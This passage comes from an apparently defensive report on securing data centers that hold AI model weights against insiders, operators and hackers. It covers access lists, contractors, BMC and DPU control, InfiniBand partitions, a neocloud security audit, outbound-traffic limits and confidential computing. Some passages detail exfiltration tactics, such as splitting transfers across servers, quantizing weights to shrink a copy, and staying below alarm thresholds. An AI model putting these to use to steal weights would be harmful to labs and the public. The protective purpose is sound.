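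*Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2023* (Langer and Aslam, 2023) describes five barriers that a visitor passes to reach a customer's machines: the lobby door, the security desk, a mantrap, the door to the server floor, and the gate of the customer's cage or cabinet. A mantrap is a small space between two doors that stops people from following someone else in.

Guards can check a visitor's identity and confirm that the visitor's name is on the customer's access list, but they usually can't tell whether the customer meant to add it. The list is therefore only as reliable as the customer's administrators and the security of their accounts.

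Customers also have to remove people from the access list. Equinix switches off a person's physical access after 365 days without a visit, while 365 Data Centers' *Policies & Procedures* sets the limit at 90 days. Neither limit would end access for a former contractor who still visits every month. An assessor can compare the badge list with the current staff lists of every firm on site, including the guard and cleaning companies.

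The operator's staff can also change the list. Whoever administers the badge software can normally create a card or extend its permissions, and the software's supplier may be able to do the same during a support session. At Equinix, guards can sign guests in on paper if the kiosk is down. If the software lets administrators delete entries, a dishonest one could create a card, use it and delete the evidence. Better systems keep a separate record of administrators' changes, and the assessor should find out who can edit that record or turn it off.

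Even an unaltered log records only which cards opened a door, so it can't establish who walked through. EdgeCore, a company that builds and runs data centers, forbids staff to hold a secure door open for anyone, regardless of title or urgency, but it lets several authorized people go through together at doors without a badge reader. The tenant should have a reader on every door to its halls and a camera that shows how many people entered on each card.

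### The stolen logins at GDS and ST Telemedia

Bloomberg's *Hackers Scored Corporate Giants' Logins for Data Centers* (February 2023) reported that hackers had obtained emails and passwords for the customer-support websites of two of Asia's largest data center operators, GDS Holdings of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres of Singapore. The theft affected about 2,000 customers.

Resecurity, the security company that found the stolen data, does not name the operators in *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations*, but it lists what the hackers took. From the Chinese operator they got a list of security cameras, with the identifiers of their video streams and rather simple passwords. They also got records with logins, phone numbers and references to ID cards, which the operator probably used to verify its customers. Resecurity estimated, with moderate confidence, that there were more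 than 2,000 of these records. The hackers took over an internal email account that staff used to register visitors. From the Singaporean operator they took a customer database of apparently 1,210 records. Resecurity thinks the hackers probably got in through the helpdesk or ticketing software in both cases.

The hackers then used the logins to look at what customers had installed and whether they could order remote hands. In January 2023 Resecurity found signs of attempts to enter the portal accounts of ten organizations. The portals had functions for remote hands, access permissions and moving equipment.

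Resecurity first warned the operators in September 2021, but the Chinese operator did not force its customers to change their passwords until around January 24, 2023, some 16 months later. On January 28 the hackers offered the data for sale, and in February logins appeared on an underground forum. Some customers told Resecurity that they had never heard of a breach.

Resecurity does not report that anyone used the logins to enter a server hall or to send a technician to a machine. It says the full impact is impossible to estimate, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against such attacks. But at a company with rules like Equinix's, someone with a customer administrator's login could add an intruder's name to the visitor list, and the intruder's ID would then match the list when the guards checked it.

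An intruder with such a login might not need to go to the site. Langer and Aslam explain that when an Equinix customer orders remote hands, the request itself authorizes Equinix's technicians to open the customer's equipment. A technician carrying out a forged request would have no reason to suspect anything.

The operator can reduce this risk by requiring a physical security key to log in. The customer can also reduce it by having two of its employees approve each new name and each remote-hands job. Guards can phone the customer about unfamiliar visitors, but they should use a number the operator stores outside the portal, since the hackers in this case had taken phone numbers too.

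### What the builders leave behind

Hundreds or thousands of people may work on a data center before its first tenant arrives, most of them for subcontractors unknown to the tenant. These firms install the doors, cameras, alarms, cooling controls and cables that the servers will later depend on. A copied key or a device hidden behind a wall panel can remain useful to an attacker for years after the subcontractors leave.

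In the last months of construction, specialists test each system under load, a step called commissioning. They need administrator accounts on the building-management software and the PLCs. Crews often share these accounts, and some equipment still has the manufacturer's default password. A specialist may also install a modem to work on the controls remotely. After the crew leaves, their laptops may still hold copies of the settings, floor plans and camera positions.

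The tenant, or the facility operator on its behalf, has to cancel all of this at the handover. At a minimum someone should:

- cancel every construction badge and issue new ones only to named people who still have work to do;
- replace the locks, or account for every copy of the master keys;
- delete the commissioning accounts and change all default and shared passwords;
- remove modems and other remote connections that nobody has approved;
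- compare the settings of the PLCs, alarms and door controllers with the approved design;
- search the server halls, including the spaces above the ceiling and below the floor, before the first machine with model weights arrives.

The landlord's handover certificate is poor evidence that anybody disabled old accounts and badges. It normally confirms that the power and cooling work as specified, and may not mention accounts or keys. An assessor can ask for a list of every account on the building systems and check the names against current staff, or try a few old construction badges on the doors.

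In a powered shell, the landlord's builders hand over the building, and then the tenant's contractors fit out the halls. The tenant has to cancel access twice, once for each group, and the second group will have worked closer to the servers. Large AI campuses tend to open one building while crews are still working on the next. Hundreds of construction workers may then be on the same site as a running cluster, so the live building needs its own fence, entrance and badge system.

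Builders also need access after the handover, because they usually have to repair defects for a year or so. Each visit should have its own ticket and escort, as for any other outsider.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would deal with much of this in the construction contracts. It requires main contractors to pass security requirements down to their subcontractors and extends background research to suppliers four or five steps away. Rooms with access to the weights need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless equipment. A tenant who leases a finished building can add some of this, but can't easily find out what is already inside the walls.

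### Who gets within reach of a server

Frequent hardware failures keep repair crews coming and going. The table shows typical arrangements, though the employers vary from site to site.

| Who | Usual employer | What the job involves |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster technicians | Cluster operator or a staffing firm | Opening servers; replacing chips, memory and drives |
| Remote-hands technicians | Facility operator or its contractor | Restarting machines, changing parts and moving cables on request |
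| Field engineers | Server or chip maker, or a service partner | Replacing boards, running diagnostics, updating firmware, taking failed parts away |
| Cabling crews | Subcontractor | Working behind the racks, next to the network ports |
| Cooling technicians | Facility operator or equipment maker | Fixing leaks and pumps; opening pipe connections at the racks |
| Electricians | Facility operator or subcontractor | Switching off power to a rack or a row |
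| Cleaners | Cleaning company | Walking every aisle, often at night |
| Guards | Security company | Patrolling; entering any room after an alarm |

Few of the people who run the building or can touch the servers work for the lab. Security assessments need to pay as much attention to objects as to people. Global Switch's *Customer Services Handbook* (2024), for its Amsterdam site, has separate chapters on deliveries, technical cleaning and waste disposal, which are all routine ways to get equipment into or out of the building.

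The risk grows with the time someone spends at a machine and with how normal the work looks. Anyone in the aisle can cut the power to a server or pull out a cable, which delays the lab's work but reveals no information.

Someone who takes an unencrypted drive can read whatever is stored on it. Model weights are often stored on the drives of many servers, because machines load them faster from a nearby drive than over the network, so a thief may need only a few drives. Some servers also have small storage chips on their circuit boards, which a technician can easily overlook when removing the drives.

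Attaching a device takes less time than removing a drive and can do more damage. If the ports are exposed, a cleaner could plug in something like RAND's attack cable without opening the server. The device may work for months before anyone looks behind the rack.

Swapping a part is the hardest of these acts to detect because repair crews do it routinely. A replacement network card or drive with altered firmware can work normally and still give an attacker a way in. An honest technician could install one unknowingly if someone tampered with it at the factory, in the warehouse or in transit. With special equipment and more time, an attacker can also read signals inside an open server, and researchers have attacked even encrypted memory this way.

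In the 2026 industry survey by the data center association AFCOM, 61% of respondents ranked human threats, from inside or outside, among their top concerns, compared with 58% for ransomware. This was the first time in ten years that human threats topped the list. In the same survey, 84% of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the previous 12 to 24 months, often by vetting vendors and contractors more strictly. Vetting can find a criminal record or a false name, but it will probably miss someone a foreign intelligence service recruits after the check.

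### Countermeasures and who has to run them

Physical defenses against a company work best when that company's employees do not run them. If the facility operator holds the cage keys, supplies the escorts and stores the video, these measures do not protect the tenant from the operator's staff.

| Measure | Who should run it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Locked cage or hall | Tenant holds the keys; operator has a sealed one for emergencies | Operator keeps a master key; a gap above the ceiling tiles |
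| Escort | Employee of the lab or cluster operator | Escort can't tell a repair from tampering |
| Two-person rule | Two people with different employers | Both work for the same firm and cover for each other |
| Tamper seals | Tenant applies and inspects them | Nobody looks at them; spares lie in an open drawer |
| Cameras and door sensors | Tenant, on its own network | Nobody compares the record with the repair tickets |
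| Destruction of failed parts | Tenant, on site | Warranty terms require the part back |

On shared colocation floors, cages separate one tenant's servers from another's. A large AI cluster usually fills a whole hall, so the hall's walls and doors serve that purpose instead. The building's operator may still keep a right to enter. 365 Data Centers, for example, tells customers that it may need access to their space to install or maintain equipment. A door sensor that alerts the tenant directly doesn't prevent such a visit, but it lets the tenant know within seconds.

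Somebody also has to respond to alarms. Thiergart and colleagues want guards to arrive within 5 minutes where protected material is in the open, and within 15 minutes where it is in approved containers. A tenant should test the guard company's actual response time, preferably at night.

The draft standard has the strictest escort rules. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them have to be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, must be escorted continuously by someone with that clearance, and the escort's organization has to log everything the visitor does. The company repeats its background check on people with that clearance every 13 months.

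Such a rule is expensive at a large site because each field engineer takes up the time of cleared staff. The cheapest remedy is fewer visits. The cluster operator can leave broken servers switched off and have a batch of them repaired in one supervised session, though this leaves some machines idle. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also suggests reducing maintenance and setting strict procedures for it, so that nobody can disguise tampering as a repair.

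A lab that rents its cluster may have nobody on site to escort the chip maker's engineers. The neocloud's employees then escort them, which protects the lab against the engineers but not against the neocloud. If the contract allows it, the lab can station a few of its own people at the site, but they need to know enough about servers to understand what they are watching.

Tamper seals show that someone has opened a server, but they don't stop anyone. A useful seal has a unique number. The tenant photographs the seal when applying it and checks it after every visit. A tenant with tens of thousands of servers will probably have to check a random sample. Better enclosures for AI chips may become available. *Technical Options* estimated that adapting existing methods to data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, and that operators could deploy a basic version within one to three years.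 It treated enclosures that could withstand an open attack by a state as a separate, harder project.

The tenant's own cameras should point at the aisles and the backs of the racks, and should send their footage to a place that the operator can't reach. The tenant needs the operator's permission to install them, so the lease should grant it. The tenant then has to use the footage along with other records. For example, a server might go offline five minutes after the tenant's sensor recorded the hall door opening, with no repair ticket. Each of these facts means little alone, but software can flag the combination within a minute, and a guard can stop the person before they leave with a drive.

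Intrusion tests show whether staff follow the rules. Equinix runs them without warning the staff on site. According to Langer and Aslam, testers often try to talk their way in with props and a convincing story, which can work surprisingly well because some employees are used to being helpful. A lab should ask for the results of these tests, or for the right to send its own testers.

Failed parts need a separate rule because a broken drive may still be readable. Manufacturers often want defective parts back under the warranty, and the field engineer would normally take them away. The lab or cluster operator should buy the right to keep any part that stores data and have its own staff shred it in the building. A list of serial numbers showing that every drive removed from a server also appears in the shredding record, with signatures from two different firms, is stronger evidence than a recycling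 company's certificate, which proves only that the company received something to destroy.

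## Who administers the network, the firmware and the management controllers

Working from an office in another country, an administrator with the right password can restart a server, replace its software or change which other machines it can reach. The administrator doesn't have to get past guards and cameras, as a technician tampering with the server in person would, and doesn't appear in the door log. An assessor therefore needs a list of these administrators and their employers, as well as an account of every badge.

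### Three networks and the people who configure them

Training data arrives over the front-end network, and the weights cross it whenever the lab copies a model to another site. Whoever configures the network decides which outside addresses the servers can reach and can usually copy the traffic. The lab can protect the contents by encrypting them before they leave the server.

Chips working on the same model exchange results over the back-end network many times a second, so a badly configured switch can slow or stop the whole run. Operators usually leave this traffic unencrypted for speed. The network normally has no route to the internet, so a thief who captured model weights there would still need another way to get them out. In Nvidia's rack-sized systems, an even faster network called NVLink connects the chips inside a rack.

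The management network carries very little data, but it leads to every server's baseboard management controller (BMC).

In a hyperscaler's region, the provider configures the network, the firmware and the management controllers. The customer chooses address ranges and firewall rules for a private virtual network, and the provider's equipment enforces them. Amazon also designs much of that equipment. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards that manage its servers use chips and firmware that AWS developed. The cards sit in the same case as the customer's machine but are separate from it. Renting a bare-metal server removes the virtualization software but not the cards. One card controls the main board through a private connection to the baseboard management controller (BMC), as AWS's *Passive communications design* explains.

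Neoclouds buy most of their equipment from Nvidia and the server makers and run it themselves. CoreWeave tells customers that it owns the InfiniBand network, the switches and their layout. It also maintains the operating system image on each server and the drivers for the chips and network cards. The customer runs its own workloads and chooses its address ranges. CoreWeave includes CrowdStrike's security software by default. It calls this service bare metal because no virtualization software runs under the customer's software, so an assessor can't tell from the term who maintains the operating system. Crusoe, another neocloud, manages the hardware and its provisioning, while Crusoe and the customer each manage parts of the networking, according to Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model*.

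A lab with enough engineers can also rent the servers and run the cluster itself. The neocloud Lambda says that its largest customers have chosen bare-metal servers and that frontier labs want direct control of the firmware. How much of the network the lab runs depends on the contract and on whether other customers use the same switches.

| What someone administers | Hyperscaler region | Neocloud cluster | Bare-metal cluster run by the lab |
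|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end network | Provider; lab sets rules for its virtual network | Neocloud; lab sets rules for its virtual network | Lab, up to the lines that leave the building |
| Back-end network | Provider | Neocloud | Lab if it has the whole network; otherwise neocloud |
| Management network and BMCs | Provider | Neocloud | Often still the neocloud |
| Firmware updates | Provider | Neocloud | Lab or neocloud, by contract |
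| Operating system | Lab or provider, depending on the service | Lab or neocloud, depending on the service | Lab |

These are typical arrangements. A lab can have sole use of a cluster in any of the three columns, so a contract granting sole use doesn't determine who holds the passwords.

### How InfiniBand separates customers

Many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a networking standard from supercomputing, for the back-end network. One program, the subnet manager, configures the machines and switches on an InfiniBand network. According to Nvidia's *Security in InfiniBand*, the subnet manager finds every switch and server, gives each an address, works out the paths between them, and sets which machines may communicate. The cluster operator normally runs the subnet manager, and whoever controls it effectively controls the network.

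The subnet manager separates customers with partition keys, or P_Keys. A partition is a group of machines that may talk to each other, and every ordinary data packet carries the 16-bit key of its partition. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit shows whether the sender is a full or a limited member. The receiving hardware compares the key with its own list and discards the packet if nothing matches. Any two members of a partition can exchange traffic unless both are limited members.

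A customer with complete control of a server still can't pick its partition, because the subnet manager writes each server's list of partitions into the network hardware. To protect that list, the subnet manager gives each network port a management key (M_Key), and the port ignores any change to its settings that arrives without the key. If the operator never sets these keys, a customer may be able to pose as the subnet manager. Another key, the SM_Key, stops an unauthorized subnet manager from taking over from the real one.

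None of these keys encrypts anything. Nvidia's security guide correctly describes them as access tokens, although a company post about new security settings claims that customers on one network are "cryptographically and logically separated" (Nvidia). A network administrator can add a machine to the lab's partition, and the keys do not hide the traffic from that administrator.

Every InfiniBand network also has a default partition, which lets the subnet manager communicate with all the machines. Nvidia's management software makes every server port a full member of it unless the operator changes the setting, according to Nvidia's *Partitioning*. A customer with a private partition may then still be able to reach everyone else through the default one. Nvidia's *Practical Guidelines* recommends one partition per customer and only limited membership of the default partition.

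Nvidia admits that operators underuse InfiniBand's security features, and attributes this to InfiniBand being less widely understood than Ethernet. It now lets operators choose a ready-made security profile with one click. In *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) had blamed the underuse on a lack of public documentation from Nvidia, and advised customers to specify in the rental contract which InfiniBand security keys they want.

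A lab that rents a whole network doesn't share it with other customers. Partitions can still limit how far an intruder can get from one server, but Nvidia's profile for single-customer networks has only a basic configuration. An export of the subnet manager's partition list shows which machines belong to which group, and the subnet manager's administrator accounts show who could change those assignments.

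### Why management controllers outrank the operating system

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory, storage and operating system. Moore's conference talk *Lights Out* (2026) describes it as an always-on server attached to your server. The BMC starts when the machine gets electricity, before the main processor runs anything, and keeps working after the main system shuts down.

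A BMC administrator can restart the server, choose its startup disk, and use its keyboard and screen remotely. The operating system starts after the BMC has set up the hardware. The lab's logging on its own system, however good, does not record what an administrator does on the BMC. The lab would see a restart, but at a large site it would look like one of the day's hardware failures.

Malicious BMC firmware and secret BMC accounts survive a reinstallation of the server's operating system because the BMC keeps its firmware, settings and user accounts on a separate chip. To remove them, the cluster operator would normally have to reset the BMC's accounts and install trusted firmware.

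Nvidia's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware from data centers and developed nine working exploits. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, published by Nvidia, warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to an entire fleet of machines.

Shared passwords can let a problem with one BMC spread to the rest. Nvidia publishes free software for cloud companies to run bare-metal sites, called NVIDIA Infra Controller or NICo (Nvidia's *What is NICo?*). NICo logs in to each new server's BMC with the factory password and then replaces it. According to Nvidia's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup*, the replacement is a single credential shared by all the servers' BMCs at the site. Anyone who obtained it and could reach the management network would control all of those servers. The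 assessor should find out how many people can look up the credential and whether the operator changes it when one of them leaves.

### Network cards with their own operating system

Many AI servers also contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. Cloud companies use DPUs to run firewalls and keep customers apart. They can't safely run these controls on the main system of a bare-metal server, because the customer has root access (full administrator rights) there and could switch them off.

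According to Nvidia's *Modes of Operation*, its BlueField DPUs normally ship in a mode that lets the host server's administrator update the card's firmware or change how it operates. In zero-trust mode, the operator can block those functions and manage the card only through the card's own processor or BMC.

The default makes sense for a company that runs its own servers. But in a rented bare-metal cluster, the default may give the customer control of the device meant to restrict the customer. An intruder who takes over one of the lab's servers could gain the same control.

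Zero-trust mode protects the cloud company and its other customers from the lab's server, but it does not protect the lab from the cloud company. When a lab says it insists on "zero trust", it probably means that its own systems treat the provider as untrusted, so an assessor needs to ask which party is untrusted.

### Who signs, installs and checks firmware

A server contains firmware from several companies, including firmware for the BMC, the startup process, the network cards, the drives and the AI chips. The manufacturer normally signs each update with a secret key, and the hardware rejects updates without a valid signature. The signature shows who released the firmware, but an old version with a known flaw usually has a valid signature too.

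Installation is normally the cluster operator's job. Nvidia's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle* describes how NICo automates it:

1. It lists the BMC and startup firmware on each new server.
2. It compares the versions with a baseline for the site.
3. It updates servers that fall short, and quarantines any it can't fix.
4. Later, it schedules further updates for healthy servers that no customer is using.

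A lab that rents the same servers for three years may leave none of them free for firmware updates. The lab then has to let the operator take some machines out of service, even though it wants every chip working. The contract should specify how soon this happens after a serious flaw becomes public.

Servers also need cleaning between customers. NICo erases the drives and checks the firmware again. Oracle's *Secure Compute* describes a further step, in which a separate hardware component wipes and reinstalls the server's firmware for every new customer. Oracle says it does this because a customer with complete access to a server could leave malware in the startup firmware or a drive's firmware.

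The operator runs most of these checks, so they protect the lab from a previous customer better than from the operator. NICo can also require attestation, a cryptographically signed report of what a machine is running, but this requirement is off by default.

A version number that the BMC reports about itself is weak evidence, because an attacker who controls the BMC may control the report too. Moore cites malware found on HPE servers in 2021 that simulated a firmware upgrade and stayed in place. For a small sample of servers, the lab can have the firmware read directly from its chip and compared with the manufacturer's copy.

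### A controller flaw that CoreWeave found

In June 2026 the server maker Supermicro published an advisory about CVE-2025-12006, a flaw in its BMC firmware that affects more than 20 motherboard models. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits CoreWeave's red team, which attacks CoreWeave's own systems to find weaknesses. The flaw lets someone with administrator rights on the BMC run unintended commands there, and Supermicro lists permanent compromise of the controller among the possible results. Supermicro knows of no attacks that used the flaw.

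The attacker needs administrator rights first, which an operator's technicians may have for a few weeks. A flaw like this could turn that legitimate access into control that lasts after the technician leaves and the operator changes the password. It therefore matters more to a lab that worries about its provider's staff than to one that worries mainly about outsiders.

The fix is new firmware, which Supermicro writes and the cluster operator normally installs. Until it is installed, the lab bears much of the risk and may not know it. Supermicro's advisory lists the corrected version for each motherboard, so an assessor can quickly compare it with the operator's firmware inventory for the lab's servers and see whether the operator keeps up with advisories.

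Attackers have used other BMC flaws. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a BMC software product, to its catalog of vulnerabilities with evidence of active exploitation. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium, the security company that disclosed the flaw, says attackers could use it to bypass the login remotely. Strong passwords don't prevent this, so the operator has to restrict the management network to its administrators.

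### The SemiAnalysis audit

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and Nishball's guide to neoclouds, also rates cloud companies that rent out AI chips. From April to July 2026 its staff tested 32 clusters at 25 providers. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) published the security results in August in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*.

The testers worked mostly from a customer's position. They compared the installed software with public lists of vulnerabilities, checked the network and storage settings, and looked for signs of other customers. They also interviewed providers and their customers. None of the vulnerabilities they found was of a new kind, and some had been public for more than three years.

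At several points the testers could see information about other customers. One provider's monitoring dashboard used a single access token that could read every customer's logs and measurements, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. At another provider, the testers used a second account, which the provider had set up for them, to show that one customer could run code on another customer's systems.

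Two of the findings concern InfiniBand. One provider had created a partition for the testers but left the default partition active. An ordinary query returned the names of 532 machines and endpoints, some of which identified other customers. The testers stopped there and told the provider to remove the default key.

This result is probably older than the rest of the audit. Nanos and colleagues say a provider's marketing staff twice asked them to remove or rephrase a published sentence about visible endpoints, which was based on a November 2025 test. The provider said its engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. If this was the same network, customers could see one another for some time before the April tests began.

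On a different provider's network, the testers had four servers and could see 80. Their servers were correctly set up as full members of a private partition, but they were also full members of the default partition, which included every machine on the network. The provider had also not set a management key. It said it had rushed the handover and had not finished preparing the cluster for production. The four servers also failed a basic connection test with each other, so the bad configuration had broken the network as well as the separation between customers. Nanos and colleagues do not report reading anyone's data over either network.

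The provider of the same cluster confirmed that its own infrastructure key gave root access to every server without a password. An employee with that key, or a thief who copied it, could read any unencrypted weights on those servers, even if the lab were the only tenant and enforced a strict two-person rule.

The testers also checked whether customers could reach the processor on the DPU, though at only a handful of providers, and found at least one server where the connection was open. Nanos and colleagues point out that the default setting trusts the server's administrator, who in a bare-metal cloud is often the customer. They add that changes to a DPU remain after its server is reinstalled, so a provider that passes machines on to new customers has to clean the card as well.

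#### What the audit can't show

Most of the findings concern clouds where several customers share networks, servers or monitoring systems, so the audit is weak evidence about a building that one lab has to itself. The findings about the provider's root key, old firmware and open management networks still apply there, because those problems don't depend on other customers being there.

Nanos and colleagues do not name the providers that failed to keep customers apart, so an assessor can't check whether a particular neocloud was among them. They also don't report how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so readers can't verify the "most" in their title, though it may be accurate. SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry, which gives it an interest in striking results.

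The choice of clusters could bias the results in either direction. The providers supplied the machines for a rating, so they had good reason to present their best work. But at least one provider was in a hurry, so its production clusters may be better than what it submitted. Nanos and colleagues say that providers confirmed fixes or testers verified them, so some of the faults no longer exist.

From a customer's position, the testers could discover that a provider's key worked on every server, but they couldn't see how many of the provider's employees had a copy. Only the provider's records would show that, and an assessor has to request them separately.

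### What read-only access is worth

Nanos and colleagues write that frontier labs rent bare-metal clusters and generally give the neocloud's staff only read-only access, but they don't name any labs or quote any contracts. Lambda's description of its largest customers is consistent with the bare-metal claim, but its own service shows what such an arrangement can leave out.

In May 2026 Lambda described a bare-metal product for single-customer clusters. The customer gets direct access to the processors, memory, AI chips, drives and a security chip used for attestation. Lambda operates the baseboard management controller (BMC), to monitor the hardware and control how the server starts, and the data processing unit (DPU), in zero-trust mode. A lab could deny Lambda any login to the operating system and still depend on it for both devices.

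How much protection a read-only limit gives also depends on what the provider can read. Temperatures and error counts are harmless, and the provider needs them to find broken machines. But a provider that can read a drive holding unencrypted weights can steal them. Limiting the provider to read-only access to the whole server would therefore protect a training run from changes but not the weights from theft.

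A provider with BMC access may also be able to bypass the restriction by restarting the server from a different disk. Encrypted drives and strict startup checks make this much harder, but the lab has to set them up so that the BMC's administrator can't turn them off.

A lab can also ask for control of the BMCs and give the provider access for one repair at a time. The lab then needs staff to handle access requests day and night, and broken machines will wait longer for repair. At a site with daily failures, many labs will probably decide that the delay is unacceptable. In that case the control table should list the provider under technical ability for the BMCs, even if the contract limits the provider to read-only access.

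A demonstration is better evidence of who controls a server than the contract. The assessor can pick a spare server and ask one of the provider's engineers to restart it and open its console through the baseboard management controller (BMC). If the engineer can do both without the lab's approval, the provider's read-only restriction covers the operating system but not the BMC.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

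A remote thief has to send the weights out over a network. The lab can limit outgoing traffic so tightly that copying them takes days, which gives someone time to notice.

Anthropic adopted this defense in 2025 and described the limits as preliminary in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It expected to tighten them until stealing the weights without detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into a large part of its systems. It also said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

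Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing this by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the shortest possible time for a theft:

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

At 10 gigabits per second, the thief could finish before the person on call began to respond. At 100 megabits per second, a theft that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would last until 2 p.m. on Sunday, which is enough time to stop it, but only if someone is watching over the weekend.

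These times assume an exact copy. If the lab stores each number in 16 bits, a thief could round it to 4 bits and shrink the file to a quarter of its size. The copy would work slightly worse, but at 100 megabits per second it would take only 11 hours to send.

A limit also has to cover the whole cluster. If 1,000 servers could each send 100 megabits per second, a thief could split the weights among them and finish in under three minutes. A thief could also stay below the alarm threshold by copying more slowly. At a tenth of the 100-megabit limit, the copy would take 18.5 days, so it makes sense to track the total sent to each outside address over several weeks as well as the speed.

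The lab's normal traffic determines how low it can set the limit on outbound data. A cluster that sends users a million words a second, at about six bytes a word, needs only about 50 megabits per second, but images and video need far more. The lab may also want to copy new weights to its other sites, which requires an exception to the limit. Anyone who can approve that exception could also use it to steal the weights, so the approval should need two people and expire after the transfer.

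#### Who controls the device that sets the limit

The calculation holds only while nobody raises the limit. Its strength therefore depends on which device enforces it and who has the password.

| Where the limit sits | Who can lift it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the lab's servers | Anyone with root on those servers | Catching mistakes and careless intruders |
| DPUs | Provider's administrators; possibly the server's administrator, in the default mode | Stopping an intruder who controls the lab's servers |
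| Provider's firewall or switches | Provider's network administrators | The same, with one limit for the whole cluster |
| Lab's own firewall on the lines out of the building | Lab's network administrators | Stopping the provider's staff, if no other line leaves the site |

CoreWeave, for instance, runs the DPUs that filter the traffic entering and leaving its servers. A traffic limit set on them would be useful against hackers who broke into the lab's software, but a dishonest CoreWeave network administrator might be able to remove it.

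If the lab runs its own firewall, the provider's staff can't change its settings, but they may know of a cable that bypasses it. The management network often has a separate connection so that administrators can still work when the main one fails, and the building's telecoms room may have others. In this case, a drawing of every line that leaves the site, checked against the actual cables, is more useful than the firewall's settings.

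Two successive limits on outgoing traffic, one run by the lab and one by the provider, are safer than either alone, because a thief would need help inside both companies or have to break into both. Each company should also keep its own count of the outgoing traffic, and the two should compare figures. If the provider's devices count 300 gigabytes more than the lab's servers recorded sending, the companies need to find out why.

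Anthropic requires outside partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. Its 2025 list of example controls includes audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders, but not limits on outgoing traffic. A site that Anthropic rents may well have such limits anyway, so an assessor would need to ask whether it does and which company set them.

The lab can test whether a limit works by sending 50 gigabytes of random data from a server to an outside address it owns, provided the provider has agreed beforehand to unannounced tests. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes a little over an hour. If it takes 40 seconds, the connection is running at 10 gigabits per second and there is no effective limit. The lab should note who raises the alarm and when, then repeat the test over the management network, which at one gigabit per second could carry the whole model out in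 under four and a half hours.

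## Encryption and attestation that keep the operator out

A cluster operator that administers the network and the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) often keeps that control whatever the contract says. Confidential computing is meant to protect the model weights from such an operator. The lab's program runs in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the machine's administrators never get.

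Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models. Without a trusted execution environment (TEE), anyone who controls the server's operating system can read the weights out of memory while the model runs.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

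Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a lab could run a finished model on another company's computers. Pattern Labs is an AI security company that now calls itself Irregular. The design has six steps:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and puts them in the provider's storage.
2. The provider starts a loading program inside a TEE. The program contains none of the lab's secrets, so all parties can inspect it.
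3. The hardware computes a measurement, a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs an attestation report that contains it. The report also includes a public key that the program has just created.
4. The program sends the report to a key service, which stores the key to the weights.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key and sends it back.
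6. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and passes them to the AI chips.

The provider carries the messages in steps 4 and 5 but can't read the key to the weights, because only the program in the TEE has the private key that decrypts it. If the provider alters the program, the measurement changes and the key service refuses the request.

Step 6 requires AI chips with their own protection because they are separate from the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Nvidia's B200 provides this protection. The chip produces its own attestation report, and its connections to the main processor and to the other AI chips in the server are encrypted. A lab can also reserve an ordinary AI chip for the TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "not airtight" because the weights reach the chip unencrypted.

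Attestation shows which program a machine loaded, but not whether the program is safe. If the loading program has a bug that leaks weights, its attestation reports will still be correct.

### Who has to hold the keys

The scheme excludes the cluster operator only if the operator controls none of the checks.

| Part of the scheme | Who should control it | What the operator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
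| Key service | Lab | Decrypt the weights |
| Verifier, the software that checks attestation reports | Lab | Accept a false report |
| Approved list of measurements | Lab, with two people for each change | Approve a program that copies the weights |
| Building the loading program | Lab, in a way that others can repeat | Insert hidden code before the measurement |

The cloud provider's own key service is the easiest to set up, but the provider could then bypass the key's access rules and decrypt the weights itself. An outsider who took over the lab's cloud account could also decrypt them. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker with the lab's administrator account at Amazon finds the encrypted weights, changes one policy and decrypts them. Cloud companies often advertise "customer-managed keys", which usually means the customer writes the rules for a key that the provider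 stores. An assessor should ask where the key is stored as well as who manages it.

A lab can instead run a key service on its own machines, perhaps at another provider. It then has to secure the connection between the two sites and write software that checks attestation reports correctly, which is easy to get wrong. The third option is to run the key service inside a TEE, so the key never exists outside a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report as effectively requiring this for SL4 and SL5. This option is awkward because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key service may have to run without interruption to keep its keys.

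The lab also needs to keep the approved list up to date. If it fixes a flaw in its loading program but leaves the old version on the list, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and take the weights. For especially dangerous models, the lab can keep the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. It should log every release of the key for all models.

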